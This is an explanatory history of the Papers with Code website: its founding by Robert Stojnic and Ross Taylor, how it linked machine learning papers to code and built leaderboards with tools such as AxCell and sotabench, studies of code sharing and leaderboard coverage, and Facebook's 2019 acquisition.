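# Robert Stojnic and Papers with Code: how the site was founded, how it worked and what became of it

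## The founders and their aims

Papers with Code was a free website for research in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. It linked papers to their code, the datasets they used and tables of the best results so far. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019 and closed it in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*.

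In *State of Deep Learning and Major Advances*, Taylor (2018) counted about 2,200 new papers a month in the field by the end of 2018. Taylor put the growth at around 3.5% a month, or roughly 50% a year, and expected some 30,000 new papers in 2019. Few papers came with an implementation, meaning code that carries out the method described. By then the site had processed more than 60,000 papers from the previous five years and had code for about 12% of them. For papers from the latest six months, the share was about 15%. These are the site's own figures and leave out any code it failed to find, so they are a better measure of how much code a reader could find than of how much existed.

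Results were hard to follow too. Researchers usually print their scores in a table inside the paper, next to a few earlier scores that they have picked for comparison. A new method can therefore look like an advance simply because its inventors compared it with a weak one, and a reader who wanted to know which method was best had to compare tables across many papers. Sebastian Ruder, who researches natural language processing (the part of the field that deals with human language), reported in *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing* that ten papers submitted to a 2018 conference all included tests on the same collection of text, yet the "best earlier result" varied dramatically between them.

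People outside the company saw the same difficulty. Hou, Jochim and colleagues wrote in *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards* that they expected keeping track of research to become even harder as new tasks and datasets appeared. In 2026 a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who said he had handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team, remembered research in those earlier years as "frustratingly inefficient". He is not a neutral source, but Ruder had described much the same problem at the time.

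### An example: BERT

In October 2018, Google researchers described a language model called BERT in a paper on arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal or conference has reviewed them. They put the code in a repository, an online folder that stores code and its history of changes. Most machine learning repositories are on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Google's version was the official implementation. Junseong Kim then wrote a community implementation for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building such models. By December, Taylor reported, Kim's version had more than 1,500 stars, the public bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like.

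Google's researchers tested BERT on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which is used to test programs that read a passage of text and answer questions about it. Here the task is question answering, the dataset is SQuAD, and one metric, or way of scoring, is the percentage of answers that exactly match a human's. A task, a dataset and a metric together make a benchmark. A leaderboard is a table that ranks all the published scores on a benchmark, and the best score reported so far is the state of the art. BERT reached the state of the art on SQuAD and ten other language tasks.

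That score is reproducible if other people can obtain it again from the paper, the code and the data. Anyone with the code and dataset can check the score by running the model, rather than relying on the word of the people who built it.

A reader without a site like Papers with Code would have looked for the paper on arXiv, the two repositories on GitHub and the rival scores on SQuAD's own website. SQuAD was an easy case because its makers kept a public leaderboard, which many benchmarks lacked.

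### Stojnic and Taylor

Stojnic has a PhD in computational biology from the University of Cambridge. Before starting the company, he was chief technology officer at two others, where he led teams that built machine learning software. Both facts come from *Atlas ML*, a short profile by his investor, Entrepreneur First, which does not name the two companies. Entrepreneur First also calls him one of Wikipedia's early core developers and says he "scaled the community to billions of users".

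His work for Wikipedia is better supported than that last claim. In January 2014 engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, announced a new search system for its sites. Price (2014) reproduced their post at length in *Wikipedia Moving to New Search Technology, Elasticsearch*. The engineers credited the old system mainly to a volunteer, Robert Stojnić. They called it a fantastic search engine that had scaled very well and had served all Wikimedia sites since 2005 or 2006. They were replacing it because it had begun to cause operational trouble in 2013 and its author was "no longer around". The Next Web's *Wikimedia will replace its search with Elasticsearch for beta users in February* (2014) named the same author. So Stojnic wrote much of a system that Wikipedia's readers used every day for about eight years. Only the investor makes the much larger claim that he brought the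 site its billions of users.

According to the investor Entrepreneur First, Taylor has a master's degree in economics from Cambridge and went on to work as a machine learning engineer in sports betting and finance. It also describes him as a well-known author of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, in Python, the main programming language of machine learning. In a one-line note about himself in 2018, Taylor listed his interests as statistical inference, machine learning and Python.

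### Deeptide, Atlas ML and the launch

The two men founded their company at Entrepreneur First, which recruits people who want to start a technology company, often before they have a co-founder, and invests in the resulting companies. Deeptide Limited, as the company was legally named, was incorporated on 31 May 2018, according to its entry in the British company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for DEEPTIDE LIMITED (11391336)*). Companies House also records that Stojnic and Taylor each held more than a quarter but no more than half of the votes from that day until Facebook took over on 13 December 2019. They traded as Atlas ML, International Business Times reported. Stojnic was chief executive and Taylor chief technology officer.

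Papers with Code was part of a larger plan. Entrepreneur First describes Atlas ML as a development platform for deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The reasoning was roughly that programmers already had Git, which records every change to a piece of code, and GitHub, for working on code together, but neither was designed for the training data and trained models that deep learning programs also depend on. Atlas ML wanted to build a community and tools to fill that gap.

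The company's stated mission was to "advance open source deep learning" (Dynamically Typed, *Papers with Code sotabench*). The founders wanted future software to be "accessible to everyone, not just large technology companies". In October 2019 they added sotabench, a free service that ran models straight from their repositories and measured their scores. Wan (2019) covered the release in *Sotabench*. By December 2019, one of the world's largest technology companies owned Atlas ML.

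The website most likely opened in June or July 2018. Entrepreneur First places the sale 18 months after the launch, which would put the launch in mid-June, though the investor may have been thinking of the company's start two weeks earlier. Taylor wrote in December 2018 that he and Stojnic had "hacked together" the site earlier that year as a first step towards keeping up with the field, and several of his statistics begin in July. The date of 3 February 2019 in Product Hunt's *Papers with Code* (2019) is that of a later release, which added leaderboards. Tian wrote about that release in *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* and credited the site to Stojnic alone, but Taylor's earlier account leaves little doubt that the two built it together.

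### Forerunners and a namesake

Others had tried to link papers to code before. Igor Carron, who writes the research blog Nuit Blanche, spent part of the 2000s asking scientists where their code was. In *It's the little things*, he recalls that some said they had not released it because they thought it unworthy. He usually replied that somebody needed it for reasons the scientists could not guess. He began a long list of implementations in his own field, compressed sensing (a set of methods for rebuilding a signal from few measurements), and was overwhelmed once releasing code had become normal there.

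The closest forerunner in machine learning was GitXiv, which Samim Winiger started in 2015. According to the project's description, reproduced in Nuit Blanche's *GitXiv because people still dont care* (2015), each entry put an arXiv paper beside its GitHub repository, with further links and a discussion, and members submitted and ranked the entries. Winiger had noticed that developers often released an open-source implementation only days after a paper appeared, and he wanted one place to collect the pairs. The site eventually stopped working. According to a notice on its GitHub page, samim23's *GitXiv*, he no longer maintains the code or the server. The repository has been read-only since 13 August 2018, a few weeks after Papers with Code probably opened. Stojnic and Taylor used software to match papers with repositories, while GitXiv had depended on its members' submissions.

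The closest precedent for listing results was NLP-progress, a GitHub repository that Ruder launched in 2018. It listed the usual datasets and the state of the art for common language tasks. Anyone could add a result or correct an error by sending a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or refuse. Ruder had found the existing lists inadequate. Nobody maintained the Association for Computational Linguistics' wiki page. The lists from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the AI Index, a yearly report on the field, were meant to cover all of AI and included only a few language tasks.

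Papers with Code built directly on this work. *Sota extractor*, the repository where the team gathered tables of results, drew on NLP-progress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's tables, SQuAD's leaderboard and several other collections. Most of these were available under a free licence, according to the repository. The founders' contribution was to put such tables on the same site as the papers and the code, and to extend them well beyond language.

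Zaur Fataliyev, a machine learning engineer in Seoul, kept a separate GitHub list that shared the website's name. He created it on 2 September 2018, after the website had opened. The list arranged conference papers by year and then by the number of stars on their code, and it had no leaderboards. KDnuggets' *Papers with Code* recommended it under that title. It became popular, and Ecosyste.ms' *zziz/pwc* shows more than 15,000 stars and no update since January 2020.

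### A free and open resource

In early 2019 the founders set out their mission in a statement, which KDnuggets reprinted in *State of the art in AI and Machine Learning*. They wanted "a free and open resource with Machine Learning papers, code and evaluation tables" and believed this was "best done together with the community and powered by automation". They wrote that they had already automated the linking of papers to code and were working on software to extract results from papers.

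Dynamically Typed found it unsurprising, given Stojnic's past at Wikipedia, that his project was open and collaborative. Tian reported that everything on the site was editable and versioned. As on Wikipedia, visitors could add missing results or correct wrong ones, and the site kept earlier versions in case a change was a mistake. In a Reddit post, Stojnic, writing as "rstoj", invited readers to join in "annotating and discussing papers" and said that the new tables had led the team to research they had not known about.

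The site also used Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons CC BY-SA. It lets anyone copy, change and republish the data, for profit or not, if they credit the source ("BY") and release any adapted version under the same terms ("SA", for share alike). The licence covered the site's own data, such as the links and the tables of results, but not the papers and code, which stayed under the terms their authors had chosen. Users could download the data in bulk, and Ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode-data* dates the repository for the full dataset to 31 January 2019. Nobody can withdraw the licence from people who already have the data and keep to its terms, so they could go on using their copies even if a later owner shut the website.

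In other ways, Papers with Code differed from Wikipedia. It belonged to a start-up with outside investors, while Wikipedia belongs to a charity. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but in February 2019 most of the data on Papers with Code came from the site's own annotators, who had sorted by hand more than 1,600 arXiv abstracts from the last three months of 2018. The community that the mission called for mostly did not exist yet.

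The site was already big, though. According to Tian, it had more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code that month, so close to half of the tasks cannot have had a leaderboard yet. The papers were also spread unevenly across tasks. Semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image with what it belongs to, had 322 papers with code, by KDnuggets' count.

When arXiv began to show links to code in October 2020, Stojnic wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "science is cumulative" and that open science speeds up progress because it makes research easier to build on. Taylor had said in 2018 that the site would not feature research without code, which he hoped would push authors to publish theirs. He also looked to what he called the "indie ML community", people outside big companies such as Google and Facebook, to write missing implementations and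 help check the results in papers.

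## Linking papers to code and datasets

Software first matched papers to code, and people then corrected and extended the results. The Papers with Code team described the procedure in an appendix to the AI Index (2021).

Programs first collected new papers from the major machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and from seven arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, language, information retrieval, neural computing and two for machine learning, one under computer science and the other under statistics. BERT was filed under language, so it was within the range of papers the programs collected.

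The programs then looked for code by pulling GitHub addresses out of the papers and by searching GitHub for repositories whose README, the introductory page that visitors see first, linked to a paper on arXiv. Searching GitHub mattered most for community implementations. Google's researchers could print the address of their BERT code in the paper, but Junseong Kim wrote his version later, so only a link in his repository could connect it to the paper.

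Some matches were false, since authors may link to a tool they only used, and a README may cite papers whose code isn't in the repository. The team ran tests to remove such matches, though the note does not describe the tests or give an error rate. Visitors could correct mistakes and add anything the software had missed. Papers with Code asked people whose publicly available papers were missing to submit them through a form and then fill in the details by hand.

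The site's data recorded whether each repository was official, whether the paper mentioned it, whether it mentioned the paper, and which toolkit the code used. The "official" label did not guarantee that the code worked, and a "community" repository could be only loosely related to the paper. For example, one record links a famous 2014 paper on image recognition to a repository that, judging by its name, is for visualising how such models reach their answers. Such a tool is useful, but a reader who wanted to rebuild the 2014 model would have needed other code.

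The team thought its coverage of core machine learning was good, but admitted to missing some applications, such as medicine and bioinformatics, because those papers usually appear in journals that charge readers. It also called its data on code "fairly unbiased" for papers that were free to read. That seems generous, because the procedure in the note searches only GitHub and would tend to miss code on a university web page or a rival hosting service. Robotics was also not among the seven arXiv categories.

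### Dataset pages

Papers with Code also had pages for datasets, such as COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of these pages listed papers that used the dataset, and each paper's page had a section on its datasets. People made these links by hand, according to *DMDD* (2023), a project that collected examples of dataset names in scientific papers. The site did not offer the links for download, so the project's researchers had to use a program to copy them from the web pages.

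Papers with Code's dataset listings had gaps. Yousuf, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction*, compared them with the output of EneRex, software that extracts details such as the datasets used from a paper's full text. One paper had used COCO, ImageNet, Kinetics and Cityscapes. EneRex found all four, but Papers with Code listed the paper only under COCO, so checking EneRex against the site would wrongly count the other three as mistakes.

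Yousuf and colleagues traced the gaps to two causes. Sometimes the site had no page for a dataset, and sometimes the page existed but nobody had added the paper to it. They did not measure how often either happened, but their scores give a rough indication. Of the datasets EneRex named, 58% were correct on 145 papers they had annotated themselves, compared with 37% on 701 papers from Papers with Code. Missing links may explain only part of the drop, because the papers were different. Still, anyone who used a dataset page to measure a dataset's popularity would have counted too few papers.

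### The completeness checklist

A link to a repository does not tell a reader what is inside, and some repositories hold only a fragment of the code behind a paper. On 8 April 2020 the team, by then part of Facebook, released the ML Code Completeness Checklist to deal with this. Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) explains its five items:

1. A list of dependencies, meaning the other software that the code needs. Users who cannot install these are likely to give up on the rest.
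2. Training code that can produce the paper's main results, with the settings and any tricks the authors used.
3. Evaluation code, which calculates the scores. Scores often depend on details too small to explain in a paper.
4. Trained models, so that other people can check the scores without the time and expense of training a model again.
5. A README with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them.

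A repository can have all five items on the checklist and still fail to run, or produce scores that differ from the paper's, so someone has to test the code.

The checklist was a companion to one about the paper itself, which Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Facebook AI Research, had introduced in 2019. NeurIPS required authors to complete the earlier checklist. The new one was optional, although Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) presented it as "part of the official NeurIPS 2020 code submission process". In April 2020 *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) described it as "recommended (but not mandatory)", and the wording for NeurIPS 2021 was the same.

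To support the list, the team took a random quarter of the official repositories from NeurIPS 2019, checked each by hand for the five items and compared the results with GitHub stars. It kept only the 200 repositories written in Python, since code in less common languages tends to get fewer stars. The 18 repositories with all five items had a median of 196 stars and a mean of 2,664, while the ten with none had a median of 1.5.

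The gap is large, but the mean is misleading. One of the 18 is PyTorch, the toolkit itself, with 36,549 stars. Without it, the mean for the other 17 falls to about 672. Another is a shared repository for Google's research, whose 7,657 stars can't be attributed to any single paper. The median is a fairer measure, and it hardly changes when PyTorch is left out.

Even so, the comparison cannot show that completing the checklist makes code popular. Large companies have the staff to tidy up their code and are well known enough to attract attention to it. Popularity can also come first, if users ask for missing parts and the authors add them. DevClass, a news site for programmers, reported that the team accepted that marketing and documentation might affect the number of stars. The method is also partly circular, because the team had drawn up the list by looking at what the most popular repositories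 had in common. Individual repositories also vary a lot. The language model XLNet had 5,114 stars without a list of dependencies, while one repository with all five items had 16.

A proper test would have changed some repositories and not others, then counted how many people could reproduce the results from each group. Stars are at best a rough sign of interest, and many people star code they never run.

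### The Code tab on arXiv

Until October 2020, readers had to visit Papers with Code to see its links. That month arXiv added a Code tab, built by the Papers with Code team, to the abstract pages of machine learning papers. The tab sat below the abstract, next to the bibliographic tools (Wan, 2020). To link official code, an author logged in to arXiv, clicked the Papers with Code icon on their user page and added the GitHub address. Other programmers could add community implementations.

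Readers who switched on the tab saw the authors' code, if there was any, and links to the community versions. In its announcement, arXiv promised "instant access" to code (quoted in Price, 2020). The information was mostly not new, but it now appeared where many researchers already read papers.

In December the two organisations opened the tab to every field on arXiv. Papers with Code launched separate sites for computer science, physics, mathematics, astronomy and statistics, and its team said it was tracking more than 600,000 papers. Many of those papers would have had no code. According to announcements that Price reproduced in *Scholarly Publishing*, edits had surged after October, and physicists and astronomers had begun adding their papers before the site officially covered their fields.

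*CoCon* (2023), a dataset about how researchers use methods and datasets together, drew on Papers with Code more than two years after the site's expansion and found that its papers still came mainly from machine learning. Most were linked to copies on arXiv.

### Did releasing code become normal?

About half of authors at the leading conferences now release code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at five of these conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. A program extracted every web address from each paper, and a language model chose the one most likely to hold the paper's code. The researchers then tried to download the repository and had the model check its contents. They adjusted their instructions until the model's answers agreed with a human's on 100 randomly chosen papers.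 The remaining errors tended to make code look slightly more common than it was.

The percentages below are calculated from their counts. "Any code" means code for training or testing a model. ICCV meets every other year, so its middle figures are for 2023.

| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2021 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
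| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 37% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| ICLR | 48% | 53% | 53% | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 30% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 37% | 47% | 36% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues write that code sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025. In their counts, the share of papers with training code fell at all five, but the share with any code fell at only three and stayed level at ICLR and ICML. So part of the change is that more authors now publish enough code to run a model but not enough to train it.

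The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers looked up citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories around then, teams presenting at ICCV in October and NeurIPS in December had little time to finish theirs. Those two conferences had the biggest drops in training code, about 11 percentage points each. Late releases are less likely to explain the drop at CVPR, which took place in June.

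Other counts differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Facebook AI reported that about 75% of the papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code, twice the share in the table for 2021. That figure probably includes any code that authors submitted or linked to, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only papers with a working public repository that contained actual code. They found many dead links and some repositories that held only a short README. They also cite a project that found code for only 20% of papers at three of the 2024 conferences, because it searched only the abstracts.

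Outside the top conferences, releasing code was less common. VentureBeat cited a 2020 estimate that 15% of AI papers came with public code. When Yousuf and colleagues ran EneRex on about 240,000 computer science papers from arXiv, it found code links in roughly 32% of the papers on language and 20% of those on machine learning. EneRex was often wrong about code links, so its figures are rough.

In the five-conference study, papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. As with GitHub stars, this doesn't prove that the code brought the citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues list the usual reasons for not releasing code: authors have no time to clean it up, the person who wrote it has left, or the company wants to keep it from competitors. They consider none of these a good excuse, although they accept that a company might release only a trained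 model and the code to run it.

It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to Papers with Code. The clearest jump on record, from 50% of NeurIPS papers in 2018 to about 75% in 2019, came before the Papers with Code checklist and the Code tab. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code submission policy, its own reproducibility checklist for papers and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce results, and these measures are the more likely cause. Papers with Code was already open and may have helped, but nobody has separated the two effects.

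The differences between conferences also suggest that the site did not determine how many papers came with code. Authors at all five could use it equally, yet in 2021, 31% of ICML papers had any code, compared with 48% of ICLR papers. The site's closure in July 2025 also cannot explain most of that year's decline, because ICLR and CVPR had already taken place and the share of CVPR papers with training code had peaked in 2022.

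The best evidence of the site's own influence is the surge of edits after the Code tab appeared, which shows that researchers would add links when arXiv made it easy. Some may have published code because of the tab, but others were surely linking to repositories that were already public.

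## Turning published results into leaderboards

With a link to the code, a reader could run a method but still not know how it compared with others. For that, Papers with Code had leaderboards, which it built from result records. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, gave these examples from the paper that introduced EfficientNet, a family of image recognition models:

| | First record | Second record | Third record |
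|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet |
| Task | Image classification | Image classification | Image classification |
| Dataset | ImageNet | ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
| Metric | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Accuracy |
| Score | 0.844 | 0.971 | 0.947 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is right, which was 84.4% for EfficientNet-B7. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Each record belongs on a different leaderboard because no two share both a dataset and a metric.

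The team started by importing tables that other people had compiled, then annotated many results in computer vision and language by hand. Users contributed a significant portion of the data and, according to the team's note in the AI Index, did so "based on their own preferences and interests". *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) explained that anyone could add a result if the paper was publicly available. A popular benchmark could therefore have a long, current leaderboard, while a good result on an obscure one could go unrecorded because nobody had entered it.

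### AxCell

Entering results by hand was slow and error-prone. Kardas and colleagues counted more than 33,000 machine learning papers on arXiv in 2019. To reduce the work, they built AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers. Its seven authors included Stojnic, Taylor and Sebastian Ruder, who had started NLP-progress.

Most machine learning researchers write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and arXiv keeps the source files. AxCell read those files instead of the finished PDFs, because the source shows exactly where each row and column of a table begins. It worked in five steps:

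1. **Classify the tables.** AxCell sorted tables into those that compare the paper's main results with other work, those that compare variants of the paper's own method (ablation tables), and irrelevant ones, such as lists of settings. It often confused main results with ablations, so it took scores from both and left the choice to the last step.
2. **Label the cells.** AxCell decided whether each cell of text named a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or something else. To do so, it looked up sentences in the paper that mentioned the cell's text. It hid the name itself, so that it would learn from the surrounding words instead of memorising famous models.
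3. **Gather context.** For every number, AxCell collected the labelled cells in the same row and column, the caption, passages that referred to the table, the abstract and the full text. A table often omits the name of the task or dataset because the authors have given it elsewhere.
4. **Link the number to a leaderboard.** AxCell compared these clues with a fixed list of 3,445 leaderboards and calculated which was the most probable match.
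5. **Filter.** AxCell discarded other people's models and doubtful matches, and kept only the paper's best score on each leaderboard.

To link a number, AxCell used Naive Bayes, a simple method of combining clues. For each leaderboard, it took the probability that a number belongs there before looking at any clues, and multiplied this by the probability of seeing each clue if the number did belong there:

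P(k | E) ∝ P(k) × P(e₁ | k) × P(e₂ | k) × … × P(eₘ | k)

Here k is a leaderboard, E is the set of clues e₁ to eₘ, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The method is called naive because it assumes the clues are independent of one another once the leaderboard is known. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it is not accurate, since a paper that names ImageNet in a caption will probably name it in the text too.

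Each clue consisted of a word or phrase, the kind of thing it might name (a task, dataset or metric) and the place where it appeared. Some clues are misleading. For instance, an abstract may mention a dataset that has nothing to do with the table. AxCell allowed for this by adding together two possibilities, that the clue was noise and that it was genuine:

P(e | k) ∝ P(noise | place) × P(kind | noise) + P(not noise | place) × P(word, kind | k)

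The chance of noise in each place came from papers people had already annotated. For a genuine clue, a word's weight was inversely proportional to the number of things it could refer to. "SST-2" was strong evidence because it referred to only one collection of film reviews. A word in the names of ten datasets counted for a tenth as much towards each.

### How well the extraction worked

Kardas and colleagues measured AxCell's accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, and recall is the share of the true records that the program finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a high F1 requires both to be high. A complete record counted as correct only if the task, dataset, metric and score were all right.

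On a set of language papers, AxCell had an F1 of 25.8 out of 100 for complete records (task, dataset, metric and score), against 7.5 for the system that Hou, Jochim and colleagues had built in 2019. Without the score, the two were nearly level, at 61.9 and 59.2, so AxCell's advantage was mostly in finding the right number. The earlier system was at some disadvantage because it worked from PDFs, although AxCell hadn't been trained on that set's leaderboards.

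AxCell had an F1 of 28.7 on the site's own leaderboards. Only 37.4% of the records it extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 23.2% of the records it should have found (its recall). The test was also favourable to AxCell, because it left out nearly half of the 5,406 annotated results, whose benchmarks were not on AxCell's list.

Leaderboards filled by AxCell alone would have been mostly wrong, so the team had people make the decisions with suggestions from the software. An annotator selected a number in a table, and the software suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the score to the right format. People still read the tables, which was the task AxCell did worst, but they didn't have to search through thousands of leaderboards.

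Kardas and colleagues tested the linking step on 56 papers whose tables people had already labelled correctly. With its fullest set of clues, AxCell ranked the right leaderboard first for 72% of results in semantic segmentation and in the top five for 97%. In speech recognition, the figures were 67% and 81%. The researchers had chosen some of the clue words by hand for these two tasks, so AxCell may have done less well on others.

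*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) later compared AxCell with several language models on 43 papers. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, recovered 49% of the leaderboards when given a list of possible names to choose from, compared with 14.5% for AxCell. Without such a list, no model recovered much more than a quarter. The task was harder than AxCell's original one because the programs had to extract every result in a paper, not only the best.

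### sotabench

AxCell and the annotators copied the scores that authors reported, so any mistake or exaggeration in those scores would also appear on the leaderboard. The team's other project, sotabench, measured the scores itself.

A researcher wrote a short Python file that specified how to run the model on the test data, then connected the repository to sotabench. According to Dynamically Typed, sotabench reran the model after every change to the main version of the code and checked whether the score matched the authors' claim within a margin set for each benchmark. Papers with Code compared this to continuous integration, the common practice of testing software automatically after each change. Synced (2019) reported that contributors had free use of graphics processors, the expensive chips that most of these models need.

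This was a much better check than copying a number from a PDF, but someone had to do extra work for each model. At launch, the team had set up only a few benchmarks and was asking others to contribute more. The check also tested the finished model, so a matching score did not prove that anyone could train the model again from the paper's description.

### The leaderboards as a record of progress

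On 30 October 2019, soon after sotabench opened, Stojnic spoke at a workshop on measuring AI that the AI Index held at Stanford University. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarised his talk in *Measurement in AI Policy*. By then Papers with Code had more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 of them with code, and over 2,500 leaderboards, up from about 500 in February.

People still did most of the annotation, with some automation. The summary of the talk ends with the question of whether researchers could build "a fully autonomous agent" that would read whole papers, check their results and keep track of the state of the art. AxCell's scores the next year showed that this was still far off. The builders of the revived site returned to the idea in 2026, using AI agents.

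Stojnic and two other speakers also warned that models could be hard to compare even on the same benchmark, because researchers trained them on different data and processed the inputs and outputs differently.

The AI Index used Papers with Code to follow technical progress "where available". For its 2021 report, it instead took results on several benchmarks from the organisers' own leaderboards, and its ImageNet figures from a separate review of papers on arXiv.

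Researchers also used the data to study the field itself. Koch and colleagues downloaded the site's data in June 2021 and found that research was concentrating on fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, made the most extensive study of the leaderboards, and thanked Stojnic for his feedback. They analysed 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language, and looked at how the best score on each had changed over time. They found three patterns:

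- **Steady growth**, as on ImageNet, where the best score kept rising over the years.
- **Saturation or stagnation**, as on UCF101, a collection of video clips. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, either because little room for improvement remained or because researchers had run out of ideas or interest.
- **Stagnation followed by a burst**, as on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, where scores barely moved for a long time and then jumped.

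A program grouped the curves by shape, with 460 in the first group, 378 in the second and 241 in the third. These came from only 654 benchmarks, because a curve needed at least five new best scores spread over at least a year. Most of the 3,765 leaderboards had far too few results to qualify, and only 51% had results from three or more different dates.

Ott and colleagues took this as a sign that many benchmarks fail to catch on, but accepted that gaps in the site's data might exaggerate the effect. Gaps could also make steady progress look like a sudden burst in the curves, if the site lacked several small improvements and then recorded a large one.

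### How much was missing

To estimate the site's coverage, Ott and colleagues picked 20 of its datasets at random, ten for language and ten for vision. Google Scholar listed 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited these datasets. The researchers read a random 365 of them and found that 14, or 3.84%, reported a result that was state of the art at the time. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain such a result. Papers with Code had such results from 95 papers, about a third of the estimated total.

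Fourteen papers are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of such papers runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, or 175 to 481 papers in the whole set. The site's coverage could then be anywhere from 20% to 54%. The researchers chose their sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is reasonable for a share near one half but larger than the share they found.

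It is also not certain what the 14 papers represent. Ott and colleagues write that they looked for record results the site did not yet cover. If all 14 were missing from the site, its 95 papers should be added to the 291, which lowers the coverage to about a quarter. Either way, the estimate leaves out benchmarks that the site did not have at all.

Koch and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found that the site favoured recent work, but that the papers it lacked "tend to be low impact", meaning that they had few citations. The two findings are compatible, because Koch and colleagues checked whether the site had a paper, while Ott and colleagues checked whether it had the paper's results. A well-known paper could have a page on the site and still be absent from the leaderboards.

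The site's coverage was probably good enough for finding the important papers on a topic, and Ott and colleagues also considered it sufficient for studying broad trends. It was less reliable for determining exactly when a record was broken or who held it, since even a paper that nobody cites can contain the best score.

### Whether the scores were comparable

A leaderboard has to specify whether higher numbers are better, as with accuracy, or lower ones, as with error rate. If the direction is wrong, the worst model could appear at the top. Ott and colleagues found that the site treated 662 metrics consistently but treated 87 as "higher is better" on some benchmarks and "lower is better" on others. They attributed the inconsistencies to problems with the data and corrected the directions by hand.

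Differences in how researchers test their models are harder to fix. When the AI Index's contributors gathered ImageNet scores, they had to decide whether to accept results from several models combined, from models tested on several crops of each image, or from models trained on extra data. Each of these practices can change the score, but a basic record of task, dataset, metric and score doesn't include them.

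Other critics object to ranking methods by a single score. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) summarised several of their arguments. A ranking by accuracy ignores a model's fairness, size and energy use, and the model at the top may do badly in practice. Such a ranking also rewards researchers for small gains on a familiar test, even if the model has only learned that test's quirks.

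Recording only the best result from each paper, as AxCell did, makes this worse. In their 2026 paper, Timmer and colleagues mention a task in which programs find names in text. The leading methods scored 91.62 and 90.32, while an older method that one paper used for comparison scored 90.20. A company might prefer the older method if it was cheaper to run, but a conventional leaderboard would not have listed it.

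Still, Koch and colleagues point out that a single agreed score lets researchers see quickly whether a new method is an improvement, without waiting for slower assessments such as peer review. Ott and colleagues wanted benchmarks to report several metrics, but they also advised benchmark creators to set up leaderboards on Papers with Code.

Better software has not solved the problem of comparability. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from graphs (networks such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule). In a check of ten papers, after Ritzert had removed rows already known to be incompatible, 99.2% of the records were correct, but the software found only 63.9% of the records it should have. Current models copy numbers almost perfectly, and much of the remaining difficulty is in deciding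 which results belong together. Ritzert warns that the leaderboard may still combine scores from different test procedures or metrics, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.

The same data suggests that leaderboards are still needed. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% listed at least one method with a score significantly below one that another paper had already reported for it. Weak comparisons of the kind Ruder described in 2018 are still common in this field. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Ritzert matched methods by name and different versions can share a name. The problem was less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose organisers maintain a public leaderboard. It was also less common on another, fairly recent set of benchmarks, so the leaderboard may not be the only reason.

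## Facebook's ownership, the closure and the revived site

Stojnic announced the sale to Facebook in a blog post in December 2019. He wrote that the team was joining Facebook AI "to further accelerate our growth" and praised Facebook for releasing code and models with its research. He promised that the site would "remain a neutral, open and free resource" and that the way it ran and the way people contributed would not change.

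Facebook did not disclose the price it paid for Papers with Code. TechCrunch's sources thought it was roughly what Facebook had paid for 75% of Scape Technologies, another British start-up, and that price was itself only estimated at $40 million. International Business Times shortened this to "$40 million" in its list of key points, which makes the figure look more certain than it was.

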